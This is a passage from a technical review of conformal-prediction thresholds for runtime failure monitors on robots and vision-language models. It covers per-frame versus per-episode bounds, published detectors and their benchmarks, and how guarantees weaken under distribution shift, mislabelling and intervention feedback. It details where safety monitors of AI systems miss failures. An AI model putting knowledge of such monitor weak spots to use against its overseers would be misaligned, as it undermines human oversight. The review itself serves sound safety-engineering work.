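If the probe gave low probabilities to collisions in similar scenes, *q*(*x*) is high and the monitor becomes more sensitive. These local quantiles guarantee nothing by themselves, so the second set supplies a correction. For each of its 856 unsafe frames, the method computes how far 1 − *p* lies above or below the local quantile. The correction *c* is the 772nd-smallest of these differences, the usual conformal rank for a 10% limit. The alarm goes off when

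1 − *p*(*x*) ≤ *q*(*x*) + *c*

As an invented example, suppose *c* is 0.05. In a scene where the probe recognises collisions well, *q*(*x*) might be 0.30, and the alarm goes off at a probability of 0.65 or more. In a scene where the probe does poorly, *q*(*x*) might be 0.70, and the alarm goes off at 0.25 or more.

The safe frames get their own quantiles and correction, which only determine whether the prediction set also includes "safe".

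The correction works because the difference between 1 − *p* and the local quantile is another score, fixed before anyone uses the second set, so the rank proof applies to it if the frames are exchangeable. The proof therefore gives the same guarantee as before, that at most 10% of unsafe paths are missed on average over all scenes. Adapting to the scene may even out the miss rates between scenes, but this isn't guaranteed.

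### Results and ablations

Marques and colleagues tested the method with two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2-8B. They used 15,321 test frames, 2,489 of them unsafe, from driving scenarios that did not appear in the calibration data. The table shows the share of unsafe frames flagged (the target was 90%) and the false-alarm rate. Each of the middle rows shows the results with one part of the method removed.

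| Monitor | Qwen, flagged | Qwen, false alarms | Cosmos, flagged | Cosmos, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM's own verdict | 4.6% | 0.3% | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| VLM's own score, cut-offs at 0.1 and 0.9 | 20.1% | 2.1% | 78.1% | 37.3% |
| Without locality | 77.5% | 27.7% | 80.5% | 30.4% |
| Without probe | 99.2% | 95.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Without two-dimensional map | 84.3% | 41.6% | 82.4% | 37.9% |
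| Without per-label correction | 70.9% | 15.4% | 66.7% | 11.9% |
| Full SLLCP | 89.6% | 51.8% | 88.4% | 44.5% |

The models' own verdicts were nearly useless as alarms, especially Qwen's. The full method came close to the target with both models but raised an alarm on about half of the safe frames.

The probe made the largest difference to false alarms. When the method used the VLM's token probabilities instead, it flagged almost every frame, safe or not. This is good evidence that, for these two models, the hidden state contained information about collisions that the answer tokens did not. When safe and unsafe frames shared one correction instead of each having their own, the method failed to flag about 30% of unsafe frames, which is expected when safe frames outnumber unsafe ones five to one.

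The row without locality is the most worrying because it is ordinary conformal prediction with a separate threshold for each label. This method missed 22.5% of the unsafe frames with Qwen and 19.5% with Cosmos, about twice the 10% limit. Under the Beta distribution, miss rates this high are practically impossible with hundreds of independent calibration failures, so the frames can't have been independent draws from one source.

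SLLCP, the full method, had false-alarm rates of 51.8% and 44.5% on the two models. Adding random alarms to the version without locality until it flagged as many unsafe frames would have raised its false-alarm rates to about 67% and 59%, so locality did better than flagging extra frames at random. But the paper doesn't include the natural comparison, which is a single threshold lowered until it flags the same share of unsafe frames. Balanced accuracy was higher without locality, at 75% for both models, compared with 69% and 72% for SLLCP.

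### What 15,321 frames can show

The study's 40,455 calibration and test frames all come from 90 simulated drives in 30 scenarios. Consecutive frames of one drive show nearly the same scene and usually have the same label. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks exchangeability. They did keep all the drives of a scenario together, in either the calibration data or the test data, so the monitor is not tested on scenes it has already seen.

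They also checked whether each result was consistent with a true rate of 90%, using the binomial distribution with a Beta-distributed rate. For 856 calibration frames and 2,489 test frames, this allows roughly 88% to 92%, and both SLLCP results fall inside. But the calculation treats every frame as independent. The test set has 38% of the frames, so it may cover about 11 of the 30 scenarios. If the correlation between misses in the same scenario is 0.1, the 2,489 unsafe test frames carry as much information as 106 independent ones. If it is 0.5, they are worth only 22, and the standard error of a 90% rate is about six percentage points, before counting the uncertainty from calibration. (The correlations are invented, since the paper doesn't report any.)

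The 89.6% and 88.4% are therefore weak evidence that the method would reach 90% in another set of scenarios. Comparisons between rows are somewhat more reliable, because all the monitors judged the same frames. The large effect of the probe is unlikely to be due to the choice of scenarios. The gain from locality is less certain, because the results are sensitive to the settings of the map and the weights, and the paper doesn't explain how these were chosen.

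A cleaner test would count each scenario once, as Luo and colleagues did with driving scenes. Farid and colleagues likewise count a whole attempt as one case in their bounds, however many images it contains. By that standard, 30 scenarios are very few. Even if all 30 included a collision, a 10% limit with 95% confidence would need 29 for calibration, leaving one for the test.

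## Judging repeatedly during an episode

A runtime monitor judges the same episode many times, perhaps once a second. Marques and colleagues set their driving monitor's threshold on single frames, with a 10% limit on the share of unsafe frames it misses. A person working beside a robot needs to know instead how often the monitor fails to sound an alarm in time for someone to step in when an episode is going wrong.

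### Why a per-frame bound is not enough

Suppose a robot arm pushes a glass off a table. The mistake becomes visible in frame 46, the glass breaks just after frame 50, and the recording runs to frame 100. A monitor that stays silent through frame 50 and raises an alarm in every later frame catches 50 of the 55 failure frames. Its per-frame miss rate is 9%, within the 10% limit, but a monitor with this miss rate could raise its alarm too late in every failed episode.

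The more often a model judges a successful episode, the more likely it is to raise at least one false alarm. If each frame has an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm, 63% of successful 100-frame episodes will contain at least one. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested failure detectors on simulated household tasks where a successful run took 427 calls to the robot's policy on average. With one judgment per call and the same 1% chance, almost 99% of successful runs of that length would contain a false alarm.

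Neighbouring frames look alike, so false alarms cluster and affect fewer episodes than independent errors would, but we can't work out how many fewer from the per-frame rate alone. With 100 frames per episode, a 1% rate could mean a false alarm in every frame of one episode in a hundred, or one false alarm in every episode.

### One score per failed episode

The remedy is to treat the whole episode as one case and give it one score. For each failed calibration episode *i*, someone marks *u*ᵢ, the last frame at which an intervention would still help. The episode's score is the highest failure score up to that frame:

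*M*ᵢ = max *S*ᵢ(*t*), over all frames *t* ≤ *u*ᵢ

With a constant threshold *h*, the alarm comes in time exactly when *M*ᵢ, the highest score up to *u*ᵢ, is at least *h*. The alarm is late or missing when *M*ᵢ < *h*, so the rank proof applies unchanged to these maxima. If *h* is the *k*-th smallest of the *n* maxima, with *k* = ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋, then on average at most a share α of failed episodes lack a timely alarm. Only the episodes have to be exchangeable, so the frames within an episode can depend on each other in any way.

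Here are nine failed episodes with invented scores:

| Episode | Highest score while intervention helps | Highest score in the whole episode |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| D | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| E | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| F | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| G | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| H | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| I | 0.91 | 0.91 |

For a 20% limit, *k* = ⌊0.2 × 10⌋ = 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest value in the middle column, 0.35. The probability that a new failed episode gets no timely alarm is then at most 2/10. The right-hand column would give a threshold of 0.74, which also catches eight of the nine failures, but only the alarms for episodes H and I are timely. The other six come too late.

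The lower threshold causes more false alarms. A successful episode triggers a false alarm if its score reaches 0.35 at any point, so long episodes are more likely to trigger one than short ones.

Several practical details affect the result:

- The number of failed episodes is what counts, however many frames each one has.
- The last useful moment comes before the damage by at least the robot's reaction and braking time, which Farooq and colleagues also used to define a timely warning. Marking it too late raises the maxima, and with them the threshold.
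- Judging more frames per second gives the score more chances to peak, so a team that changes the frame rate has to set the threshold again.
- The calibration recordings should run without interventions, since a rescued episode never shows what would have happened.

It can be hard to mark when a failure happens. The annotators for *SAFE* chose the point at which they would have taken over from the robot. When a policy froze or kept missing its grasp, no single moment stood out, so they waited a few seconds or a few more attempts before marking a failure. They marked some plausible-looking runs as failing only when time ran out, and a monitor can't be expected to give much warning of those failures.

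### Thresholds set from successful runs

Most published robot failure detectors calibrate on successful runs. SAFE, Foresight, FailureSpot and FAIL-Detect (a 2025 method by Xu and colleagues) all do this with a threshold that varies over time. This limits false alarms but not misses, so measuring the miss rate requires a separate test on failed runs.

The threshold is called a functional conformal band, because it treats a run's whole score curve as one case. Zhang and colleagues build it as follows:

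1. Compute the failure score at every time step of *n* successful runs.
2. At each time step *t*, compute the average score μ(*t*) and a measure of its spread σ(*t*) across the runs.
3. For each run, find its largest excess over the average, in units of the spread: *R*ᵢ = max over *t* of (*s*ᵢ(*t*) − μ(*t*)) / σ(*t*).
4. Find *q*, the value that a share 1 − α of the *R*ᵢ do not exceed.
5. Set the threshold at δ(*t*) = μ(*t*) + *q* × σ(*t*), and raise an alarm as soon as the score reaches it.

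Suppose *q* is 2. While the arm reaches for a cup, successful runs have an average score of 0.10 and a spread of 0.05, so the threshold is 0.20. During the grasp, the average is 0.40 and the spread is 0.10, so the threshold is 0.60. A score of 0.45 would raise an alarm during the reach but not during the grasp, where such scores are normal. However, the band depends on elapsed time, so if a robot starts its grasp late, its scores may be compared with the wrong part of the band.

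Step 3 makes the bound hold for a whole run. It reduces each run to one number, as the episode maximum does, and a new successful run raises a false alarm only if its number reaches *q*. The rank proof applies exactly only if μ and σ come from different runs than *q* does. In Zhang and colleagues' formulas, all three come from the same runs. Each calibration run therefore pulls the average towards itself, which makes its *R*ᵢ a little too small, so new runs will tend to leave the band more often than intended. Splitting the successful runs into two groups, one for μ and σ and the other for *q*, would solve this.

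The same construction can bound misses. Here μ and σ still come from one group of successful runs, *R*ᵢ is computed for each failed episode up to its last useful moment, and *q* is the *k*-th smallest of these values.

### SAFE and its relatives

*SAFE* monitors vision-language-action policies using hidden states that the policy already computes. At each step, it feeds the states from the policy's last layer, before they become a motor command, to a network of one or two layers. One version, an LSTM, has a memory of earlier steps and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The other, an MLP, scores each step separately and adds up the scores, so its total rises throughout every run, including successful ones. A constant threshold would therefore flag any run that lasted long enough, which is one reason to use a band.

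Both versions train on runs from several tasks at once, with each run labelled only as a success or failure, and the test includes tasks that were not in training. The simulated tests covered the policies OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀-FAST. The real-robot test used a Franka arm on 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. The table gives the AUROC calculated from the highest score in each run.

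| Failure score | Simulation, known tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, known tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, MLP version | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| SAFE, LSTM version | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Distance to hidden states of past runs | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Probability of the least likely action token | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

The token row covers only the policies that produce tokens. The policy's hidden states are clearly more informative than its token probabilities, but their score of 0.64 on new real-world tasks is weak for an alarm. On new tasks, the bands also had false alarm rates above α on three of the five benchmarks.

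In such tests, the length of an episode can reveal whether the robot succeeded. The LIBERO simulator stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed runs continue to the time limit. A detector that only counted seconds would separate successes from failures perfectly. *SAFE* therefore cut all LIBERO runs of a task to the length of the shortest one when computing AUROC. A team that uses the maximum score from each episode needs a similar precaution, because a longer run has more chances to produce a high score.

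With π₀-FAST in simulation, the MLP version flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step. The robot had barely moved by then, so the detector may have been responding to a difficult task or starting position more than to a mistake in progress. Such an alarm counts as timely and could help an operator decide whether to start, but it gives them little idea of what to prevent.

Labels may also affect timing. In *SAFE*, every step of a failed run counts as failure during training, including the normal start. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) labels individual steps instead. To reduce manual labelling, it first trains the detector on warning signs in the policy's commands, such as conflicting successive plans or a robot that hardly moves. People then label only the runs on which this detector is most uncertain. According to Ma and colleagues, FAIL-Detect measures how far the current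 state is from states seen in successful runs.

*Foresight* uses a video model to predict how the scene will change under the planned action, and a small network scores the sequence of predictions. It doesn't need access to the policy's internals. On the long household tasks, *Foresight* had a balanced accuracy of 0.78 and an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 and 0.72 for the LSTM version of *SAFE*.

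Two choices weaken Foresight's conformal guarantee. Foresight trained its predictor on data that included the calibration runs, so the score was not fixed before calibration. It also tuned α to maximize balanced accuracy, choosing α = 0.02 on two benchmarks and 0.20 on the third, so α was not a false-alarm limit set in advance.

### Three ways to set the threshold

In November 2026, Podolinsky and colleagues compared thresholds on episodes with marked failure times. Their detector is another small network that reads a policy's hidden states, but they train it only on the part of a failed episode before the failure. This improved early detection on simulated tasks that required a new skill. The area under the curve of early detections against false alarms, for false-alarm rates up to 40%, was 39% of the maximum, compared with 22% when they labelled every step of failed episodes as failure,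 as *SAFE* does. Training on the steps just before the failure and everything after it gave 17%, perhaps because the network learned what a failed scene looks like instead of what leads up to a failure.

They applied three threshold methods to this detector's scores. Max-conformal sets one constant threshold using the highest score from each successful episode. The functional band also uses only successful episodes. Learn Then Test returns a threshold only if, with 90% confidence, it meets both a false-alarm limit and an early-detection target. An early detection is an alarm at or before the marked failure time.

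The table shows results for a 20% false-alarm limit over 14 runs with different data splits, tested on new episodes of known tasks. Learn Then Test also had to certify that the detector catches at least 35% of failures early. The averages in its row cover only the runs that produced a threshold.

| Method | Runs with a threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Failures caught early | Runs within the 20% limit |
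|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-conformal | 14 of 14 | 19.2% | 72.9% | 8 of 14 |
| Functional band | 14 of 14 | 18.0% | 54.4% | 11 of 14 |
| Learn Then Test | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 58.1% | 7 of 7 |

Max-conformal guarantees only that the average stays within the limit, and at 19.2% it does. Six of 14 runs exceeded the limit, which is about what such a guarantee allows. Podolinsky and colleagues point to these runs when they warn that methods which always return a threshold can create a false sense of safety. However, the comparison reflects the difference between the two kinds of guarantee more than a fault in max-conformal.

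The certified detection rate is only 35%, which allows up to 65% of failures to pass without a timely alarm, and even this guarantee was available in only half the runs. No early-detection target passed in enough runs with a 10% false-alarm limit. With a 50% limit, the certified rate was 65%, in 10 of 14 runs. The measured rates were better than the certified ones, but a safety case can't rely on them.

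Much of the difficulty comes from limiting false alarms and late or missed alarms at the same time. Each calibration set had 92 to 120 failed episodes, which is enough for a 5% limit on late and missed alarms with 95% confidence if the team sets no limit on false alarms.

Gemini 3.5 Flash marked the failure times from video, so the guarantee is relative to the times it marked. Shifting all of them one or two seconds later did not change the detector's rank on these simulated tasks.

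None of these results measures a VLM's verdict. *SAFE*, FailureSpot and Podolinsky's detector mostly use the internal states of the policy that controls the robot, and Foresight uses a video model's predictions. The episode-level method would work the same way for a VLM judge, but the reported accuracy and timing would not apply. *SAFE* adds less than a millisecond per step, whereas Ma and colleagues note that querying a large VLM at every step takes a lot of computation. They add that a judge that relies on camera images usually detects a failure only once it is visible.

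### A VLM that chooses among predicted outcomes

A VLM can give an earlier warning if it sees a prediction of what the robot is about to do. In Yuan and colleagues' method, Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering, the policy suggests ten motions. A learned world model predicts what the cameras would show after each one, and Gemini 3 Flash describes each predicted outcome in a sentence. After merging descriptions with the same meaning, Gemini 2.0 Flash rates how well each remaining one fits the instruction, along with the option "none of the above". This happens two or three times per task, for instance before grasping a cup and again before placing it.

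Calibration treats the whole task as one case. For each calibration task, someone marks every correct option at every step, and the score depends on the worst one:

κ = 1 − (lowest probability given to any correct option at any step)

Suppose the instruction is to put a cup away, and either of two bins is correct. Before the grasp, the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.90. Before the placement, it gives the left bin 0.55 and the right bin 0.40. The lowest of these three probabilities is 0.40, so κ = 1 − 0.40 = 0.60.

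The study used 80 calibration tasks and a target of 85%, so the cutoff is the 69th-smallest κ. If that value is 0.60, the prediction set at each step contains every option with a probability of at least 0.40. If a new task's κ is at or below the cutoff, the correct option is in the prediction set at every step. The guarantee therefore covers whole tasks, even though each choice affects what the robot sees next.

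The robot's response depends on the set:

- If the set contains a single motion, the robot carries it out.
- If it contains more than one option, the robot asks the user a question, such as which bin to use.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its motion by remote control.

The corrections train an addition to the policy, and the threshold then has to be set again. In the cup task, people intervened for 6% of the steps, counting each question as one step. The figure was 10% when a person watched and intervened at will, and 16% when disagreement between several policies triggered the request for help.

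After a question is answered, a VLM rewrites the instruction to include the answer, and the choice starts again. The worst-step score doesn't include these extra rounds, so strictly speaking, the 85% guarantee doesn't cover them.

### Plain, step-by-step and intent-based scores

Yuan and colleagues compared three ways of getting the probabilities. The plain version asks the VLM for a probability for each option, and the step-by-step version has it reason about the instruction first. The intent-based version asks what the user might have meant, how likely each meaning is, and how well each option fits each meaning. It then combines the answers:

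P(option) = Σ P(option | meaning) × P(meaning | instruction), summed over the possible meanings

Suppose a user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", all ten motions lead to the right-hand hole, and the VLM gives a 70% chance that the user is right-handed. For a right-handed user, the right-hand hole has a probability of 0.95 and "none of the above" has 0.05. For a left-handed user, these values are reversed. The overall probability is therefore 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68 for the right-hand hole and 0.32 for "none of the above". A plain query, by contrast, strongly favours the right-hand hole because every description mentions it.

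Half of the test's 40 tasks had ambiguous instructions. Across one simulated and two real-robot tasks, the intent-based score gave the best balance between including the correct options and avoiding needless questions. The step-by-step score often rated clear instructions as ambiguous, so the robot asked about nearly every task. The plain score tended to be overconfident or to leave out correct options.

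In these tests, the VLM wrote out its probabilities as numbers. The method's formulas use the probabilities of the option tokens, but the researchers got worse results with those. The token probabilities were often so concentrated on one option that other valid options dropped out.

Forty tasks are too few to check an 85% target closely, because the standard error is almost six percentage points, and about eight for the 20 ambiguous tasks alone. In the cup task, the test and calibration instructions came from the same list, so the test used new motions but no new wording.

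The 15% error allowance applies to all kinds of tasks pooled together. In 10 of the 80 real-robot calibration tasks (12.5%), none of the proposed motions could place the object as instructed, so a system could stay within the allowance without ever recognising that the policy was incapable. This system did much better, usually assigning more than half the probability to "none of the above" in such cases.

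### When the description is wrong

The theorem assumes that every description matches what would really happen, so it doesn't cover mistakes by the VLM that writes the descriptions. This VLM judges failure by looking at the predicted image and deciding, for example, whether the cup stands in a bin or lies on its edge. If it gets this wrong, the set can contain the "correct" sentence while the motion behind it fails.

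If the description of the executed motion is wrong in a share *w* of tasks, the guarantee for real outcomes falls from 85% to 85% − *w* in the worst case. For example, if *w* is 10%, the guarantee falls to 75%.

The cup trials show how often the chosen motion failed in practice. Each row covers 20 trials, so one trial accounts for five percentage points.

| Instructions | System | Task succeeded | Rightly asked for help | Chosen motion failed | Asked needlessly |
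|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | VLM choice without calibration | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Clear | With prediction sets and questions | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Clear | After training on corrections | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Ambiguous | VLM choice without calibration | 50% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| Ambiguous | With prediction sets and questions | 65% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Ambiguous | After training on corrections | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

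Prediction sets and questions helped most with ambiguous instructions, where they cut the number of trials with failed motions from eight to two. After training on corrections, the robot attempted every task itself, and that number rose to four. The final success rate over all 40 trials was 85%, which Yuan and colleagues present as support for their theorem. The result is encouraging, but the theorem concerns the choice between descriptions, so it doesn't predict the success rate.

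The results don't separate failures caused by a wrong choice from those caused by a wrong prediction or description. Performance was lower in simulation and on a task that required inserting a block into a hole, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the world model's difficulty with precise contact. The VLM that writes the descriptions may also contribute, since most FailBench detectors were close to chance on assembly.

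A stricter calibration would run the proposed motions and mark an option as correct only if its motion succeeded. Errors in the predictions and descriptions would then raise κ, and the robot would ask for help more often instead of failing unexpectedly. This requires trying up to ten motions from the same starting position, which is simple in a simulator but slow on a real robot because someone has to reset the scene each time.

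## When the conditions of the guarantee fail

The bound on missed failures assumes that new failures resemble the calibration failures, that the labels are right and that the score is still computed the same way. All three assumptions may well fail if a robot works for months. The true miss rate then changes, but the threshold stays fixed and the alarm's output doesn't show the change.

### New tasks, new places and staged failures

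Suppose a team calibrates in a bright laboratory and then moves the robot to a dim warehouse. The miss rate rises if the VLM gives failures lower scores there, because more of them fall below the threshold, and it falls if the VLM gives them higher scores. Less visible changes can also change the miss rate. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behavior.

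Podolinsky and colleagues also tested their thresholds on new tasks. With the 20% limit, max-conformal's average false-alarm rate rose from 19.2% on familiar tasks to 37.2%, and the share of failures caught early fell from 72.9% to 61.8%. Learn Then Test had met both its targets in all seven certified runs on familiar tasks. On new ones, five of these runs still met the false-alarm limit and four met the 35% early-detection target. This method held up better mainly because it started with slack: its false-alarm rate on familiar tasks was about half the limit. (Some of these runs share the same new tasks, so they are not seven separate tests.)

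Staged failures cause a similar problem. Researchers may have someone drive the arm and drop the cup on purpose because natural failures can be slow to collect. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that natural failures are often less conspicuous, such as a peg stopping just short of its hole or the gripper letting go slightly too early. Suppose 80% of natural failures look like the staged ones, and the alarm misses 10% of those. If it misses 60% of the subtler remainder, the overall miss rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%, twice the 10% limit.

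It is unclear how large this effect is in practice. People staged the failures in RoboFAC, FailBench's easiest source, while those in REASSEMBLE, its hardest, happened naturally. But the two sources also contain different tasks, so staging may not explain the difference in difficulty. Gemini 3 Flash missed most of the failures in REFLECT, even though they were staged. The safest course is to calibrate on natural failures and use staged ones for training or choosing a prompt.

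### SAFECAST: calibrating on disturbed runs

A team that knows roughly what will change can create those changes in advance. In August 2026, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried this with the kind of detector used in *SAFE*, a small network that reads a robot policy's hidden states. They disturbed the robot's tasks and ran the policy again:

- In simulation, they added distractor objects to the scene, or had ChatGPT reword the instruction without changing its meaning.
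- On a real Franka arm, they added clutter, new backgrounds and new objects, and used reworded or negated instructions.

One study added runs with milder disturbances to the detector's training data, its calibration data or both, then tested the detector under stronger disturbances. The tests included 2,406 simulated runs per policy and real runs with new tasks, different lighting and altered starting positions.

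The table shows F1 averaged over α settings from 0.1 to 0.9. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real.

| Detector | π₀, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π₀, real | π₀-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "failure" | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Disturbed runs in training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
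| Disturbed runs in calibration only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Disturbed runs in both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Disturbed runs helped in every column, but by this measure most of the gain came from training a better score. Changing only the calibration data added at most 0.04. Calibration accounts for a larger share of the gain on the paper's other measure, which the paper calls ROC-AUC. That curve covers only the thresholds that the α settings produce, so the values are not comparable with ordinary AUROC.

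With real π₀, every version did worse than always answering "failure". At α = 0.1, the full method's F1 was 0.30, which means it missed more than half of the failures.

Like SAFE, SAFECAST sets its thresholds from successful runs, so it doesn't guarantee a limit on missed failures. If disturbed successes get higher scores, adding them raises the threshold and more failures go undetected. This may explain why adding disturbed runs only to the calibration data lowered F1 for all four policies at the strictest settings, α = 0.02 and 0.05. A team that wants to limit missed failures should add disturbed failures, which tend to lower the threshold.

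Rajaprakash and colleagues also tried dim and coloured lighting, new tabletop textures, passive-voice instructions and phrasings such as "do not place it anywhere except on the plate". Pooling all of these generally worked less well than using only distractors and simple rewording.

Including disturbed runs in the calibration set doesn't restore the formal guarantee, because a pooled set gives a bound only for its own mixture of conditions. A stricter option is to compute a separate threshold for each condition and use the lowest. The bound then holds for any mixture of those conditions, but each one needs enough failures of its own, and any condition left out of calibration remains uncovered.

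### Reweighting old failures

If the new site differs only in how often each kind of scene occurs, the old failures may be enough. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction for this case. Each calibration failure gets a weight *w*, the density ratio: how common its kind of scene is in the new conditions, divided by how common it was during calibration. The threshold is the highest calibration score *t* for which

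(*w*_new + total weight of calibration failures below *t*) / (*w*_new + total weight of all calibration failures) ≤ α,

where *w*_new is the weight of the attempt being judged. With equal weights, this is the ordinary threshold.

Suppose 80% of the calibration attempts were in bright light and 20% in dim light, but attempts at the new site are split evenly between the two. Bright scenes get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and dim scenes get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The calibration set has 40 bright failures and 10 dim ones, and the three lowest scores all belong to dim failures. With a 10% limit, the ordinary threshold is the fifth-lowest score. The weighted threshold is the second-lowest, because two dim failures below the threshold would use up the 10% allowance.

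Weighting also reduces the effective size of the calibration set, and *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) warns that this makes the realised coverage vary more. A common estimate of the effective size is (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², which is 32 here instead of 50.

The method assumes that outcomes in each kind of scene follow the same pattern as they did during calibration. If a new policy fails differently in dim light, knowing how often the light is dim doesn't correct for the change. The method also can't handle a kind of scene that never occurred during calibration, because the density ratio is then infinite.

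For camera images, the team has to estimate the ratio, usually by training a classifier to tell old images from new ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) did this for classifiers that flag harmful content. Every calibration example was harmless and every example after the shift was harmful, so the labels had changed along with the inputs, and the weights can't correct for a change in labels. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, prove bounds on the error rate that include a term for mistakes in the estimated weights, but the team still needs to know how large those mistakes are.

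### Bounds that loosen with the size of the shift

Another approach keeps the old threshold and bounds the miss rate after the shift. The total variation distance *d* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If the distribution of failure scores has shifted by *d*, the average miss rate is at most α + *d*. For example, a shift of 0.05 raises a 10% limit to 15%.

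*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows that the guarantee is affected only by the change in scores, which can be much smaller than the change in the data. Repainting the laboratory changes every image, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee if the VLM's scores stay the same. For an alarm, the largest gap between the old and new cumulative score curves, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is enough to bound how much the guarantee weakens. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) uses this distance to get generally tighter bounds.

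The shift is hard to measure. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate total variation without knowing the densities, and proposes other bounds that use unlabelled data. A team could measure the gap between score curves from new failures, but if it had enough of them, it could recalibrate instead.

For gradual drift, Barber and colleagues give older cases less weight, for example ρ raised to the power of the case's age. On Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% coverage target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. But forgetting old cases faster raises the lowest limit the method can support. The failures' total weight stays below ρ/(1 − ρ) no matter how many the team collects, so the limit can't go below 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.9, the strictest possible limit is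 10%.

### Adjusting the threshold after each failure

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, drops the assumption of exchangeability and learns from errors as they happen. A simple version for alarms updates the threshold *h* after each failure:

*h*_new = *h*_old + γ(α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the alarm missed the failure and 0 if it caught it. With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.05, a miss lowers the threshold by 0.045 and a catch raises it by 0.005.

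Adding up the updates over *T* failures gives

misses / *T* = α + (*h*_first − *h*_last) / (γ*T*).

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the threshold can't drift far outside that range. If it falls below 0, the alarm catches every failure and the threshold rises again. The miss rate over the first *T* failures is therefore at most α + (1 + γ)/(γ*T*), whatever happens to the robot. With these settings, the bound is 31% after 100 failures and 12.1% after 1,000.

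The guarantee covers only the long-run average. The alarm could miss every failure in the week after a lamp breaks and still meet the guarantee by missing fewer later. The guarantee also depends on someone discovering the misses. If half of them go unnoticed, the updates bring the noticed misses to 10% of the known failures, but the true miss rate is then about 18%.

### When the robot stops at every alarm

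An alarm that stops the robot also changes the data the team collects afterwards. The annotators for *SAFE* worked from runs in which nobody had intervened. Once alarms stop the robot, nobody learns whether a stopped attempt would have failed. The failures that run to completion are mostly the ones the alarm missed, and they all score below the threshold. Recalibrating on them alone would push the threshold down each time, until the alarm went off almost constantly.

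If the interventions also help train the policy, the mix of failures changes. Suppose an alarm catches 90 of every 100 failures, and training on the caught ones eliminates 80 of them. That leaves 20 failures, and the alarm still misses 10 of them. The robot is much safer, but the miss rate has gone from 10% to 50%.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same loop for groups of robots. Updating the safety margins changes the control policies, which changes the future scores. One remedy is to limit how much the policy may change at a time. In *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the user sets the largest allowed density ratio between the new policy and the old one. For an alarm, if no kind of failure becomes more than *b* times as common among failures, the average miss rate is at most *b*α.

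The team can also let a random sample of attempts continue despite an alarm, in simulation or wherever a failure would do little harm. If it ignores one alarm in ten, it gives each failure it observes this way a weight of 10 in the next calibration.

### When a VLM supplies the labels

Labelling failures by hand is slow. Podolinsky and colleagues instead used Gemini 3.5 Flash to mark the time and type of failure, at about one cent per failed episode. If a VLM also labels which attempts failed, its mistakes affect the bound on misses.

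Let β be the share of true failures that the VLM labels as successes. Conformal prediction limits misses among the attempts *labelled* as failures to α. A missed true failure belongs to one of two groups:

- The VLM labelled it a failure, and it scored below the threshold. Such attempts make up at most α × P(labelled failure) of all attempts.
- The VLM labelled it a success. Such attempts make up β × P(failure) of all attempts, and in the worst case the alarm misses every one.

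Adding the two and dividing by P(failure) gives

miss rate ≤ α × P(labelled failure) / P(failure) + β.

For example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 attempts fail. With β = 0.3, the VLM labels 140 of these failures correctly and 60 as successes. If it also labels 5% of the 800 successes as failures, that adds 40, for 180 labelled failures in all. With α = 0.1, the alarm may miss 18 of the 180, and all 18 may be real failures. It may also miss the 60 failures that the VLM labelled as successes. The alarm could therefore miss 78 of the 200 real failures, which raises the bound on the miss rate from 10% to 39%.

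The worst case is realistic if the same VLM supplies both the labels and the scores. Suppose it labels an attempt a failure only when the score is at least 0.5. Every labelled failure scores at least 0.5, so the alarm threshold is also at least 0.5. The alarm misses all 60 mislabelled failures because they score below 0.5, and the true miss rate is at least 30%. A test on attempts labelled by the same VLM would still show a miss rate of about 10%.

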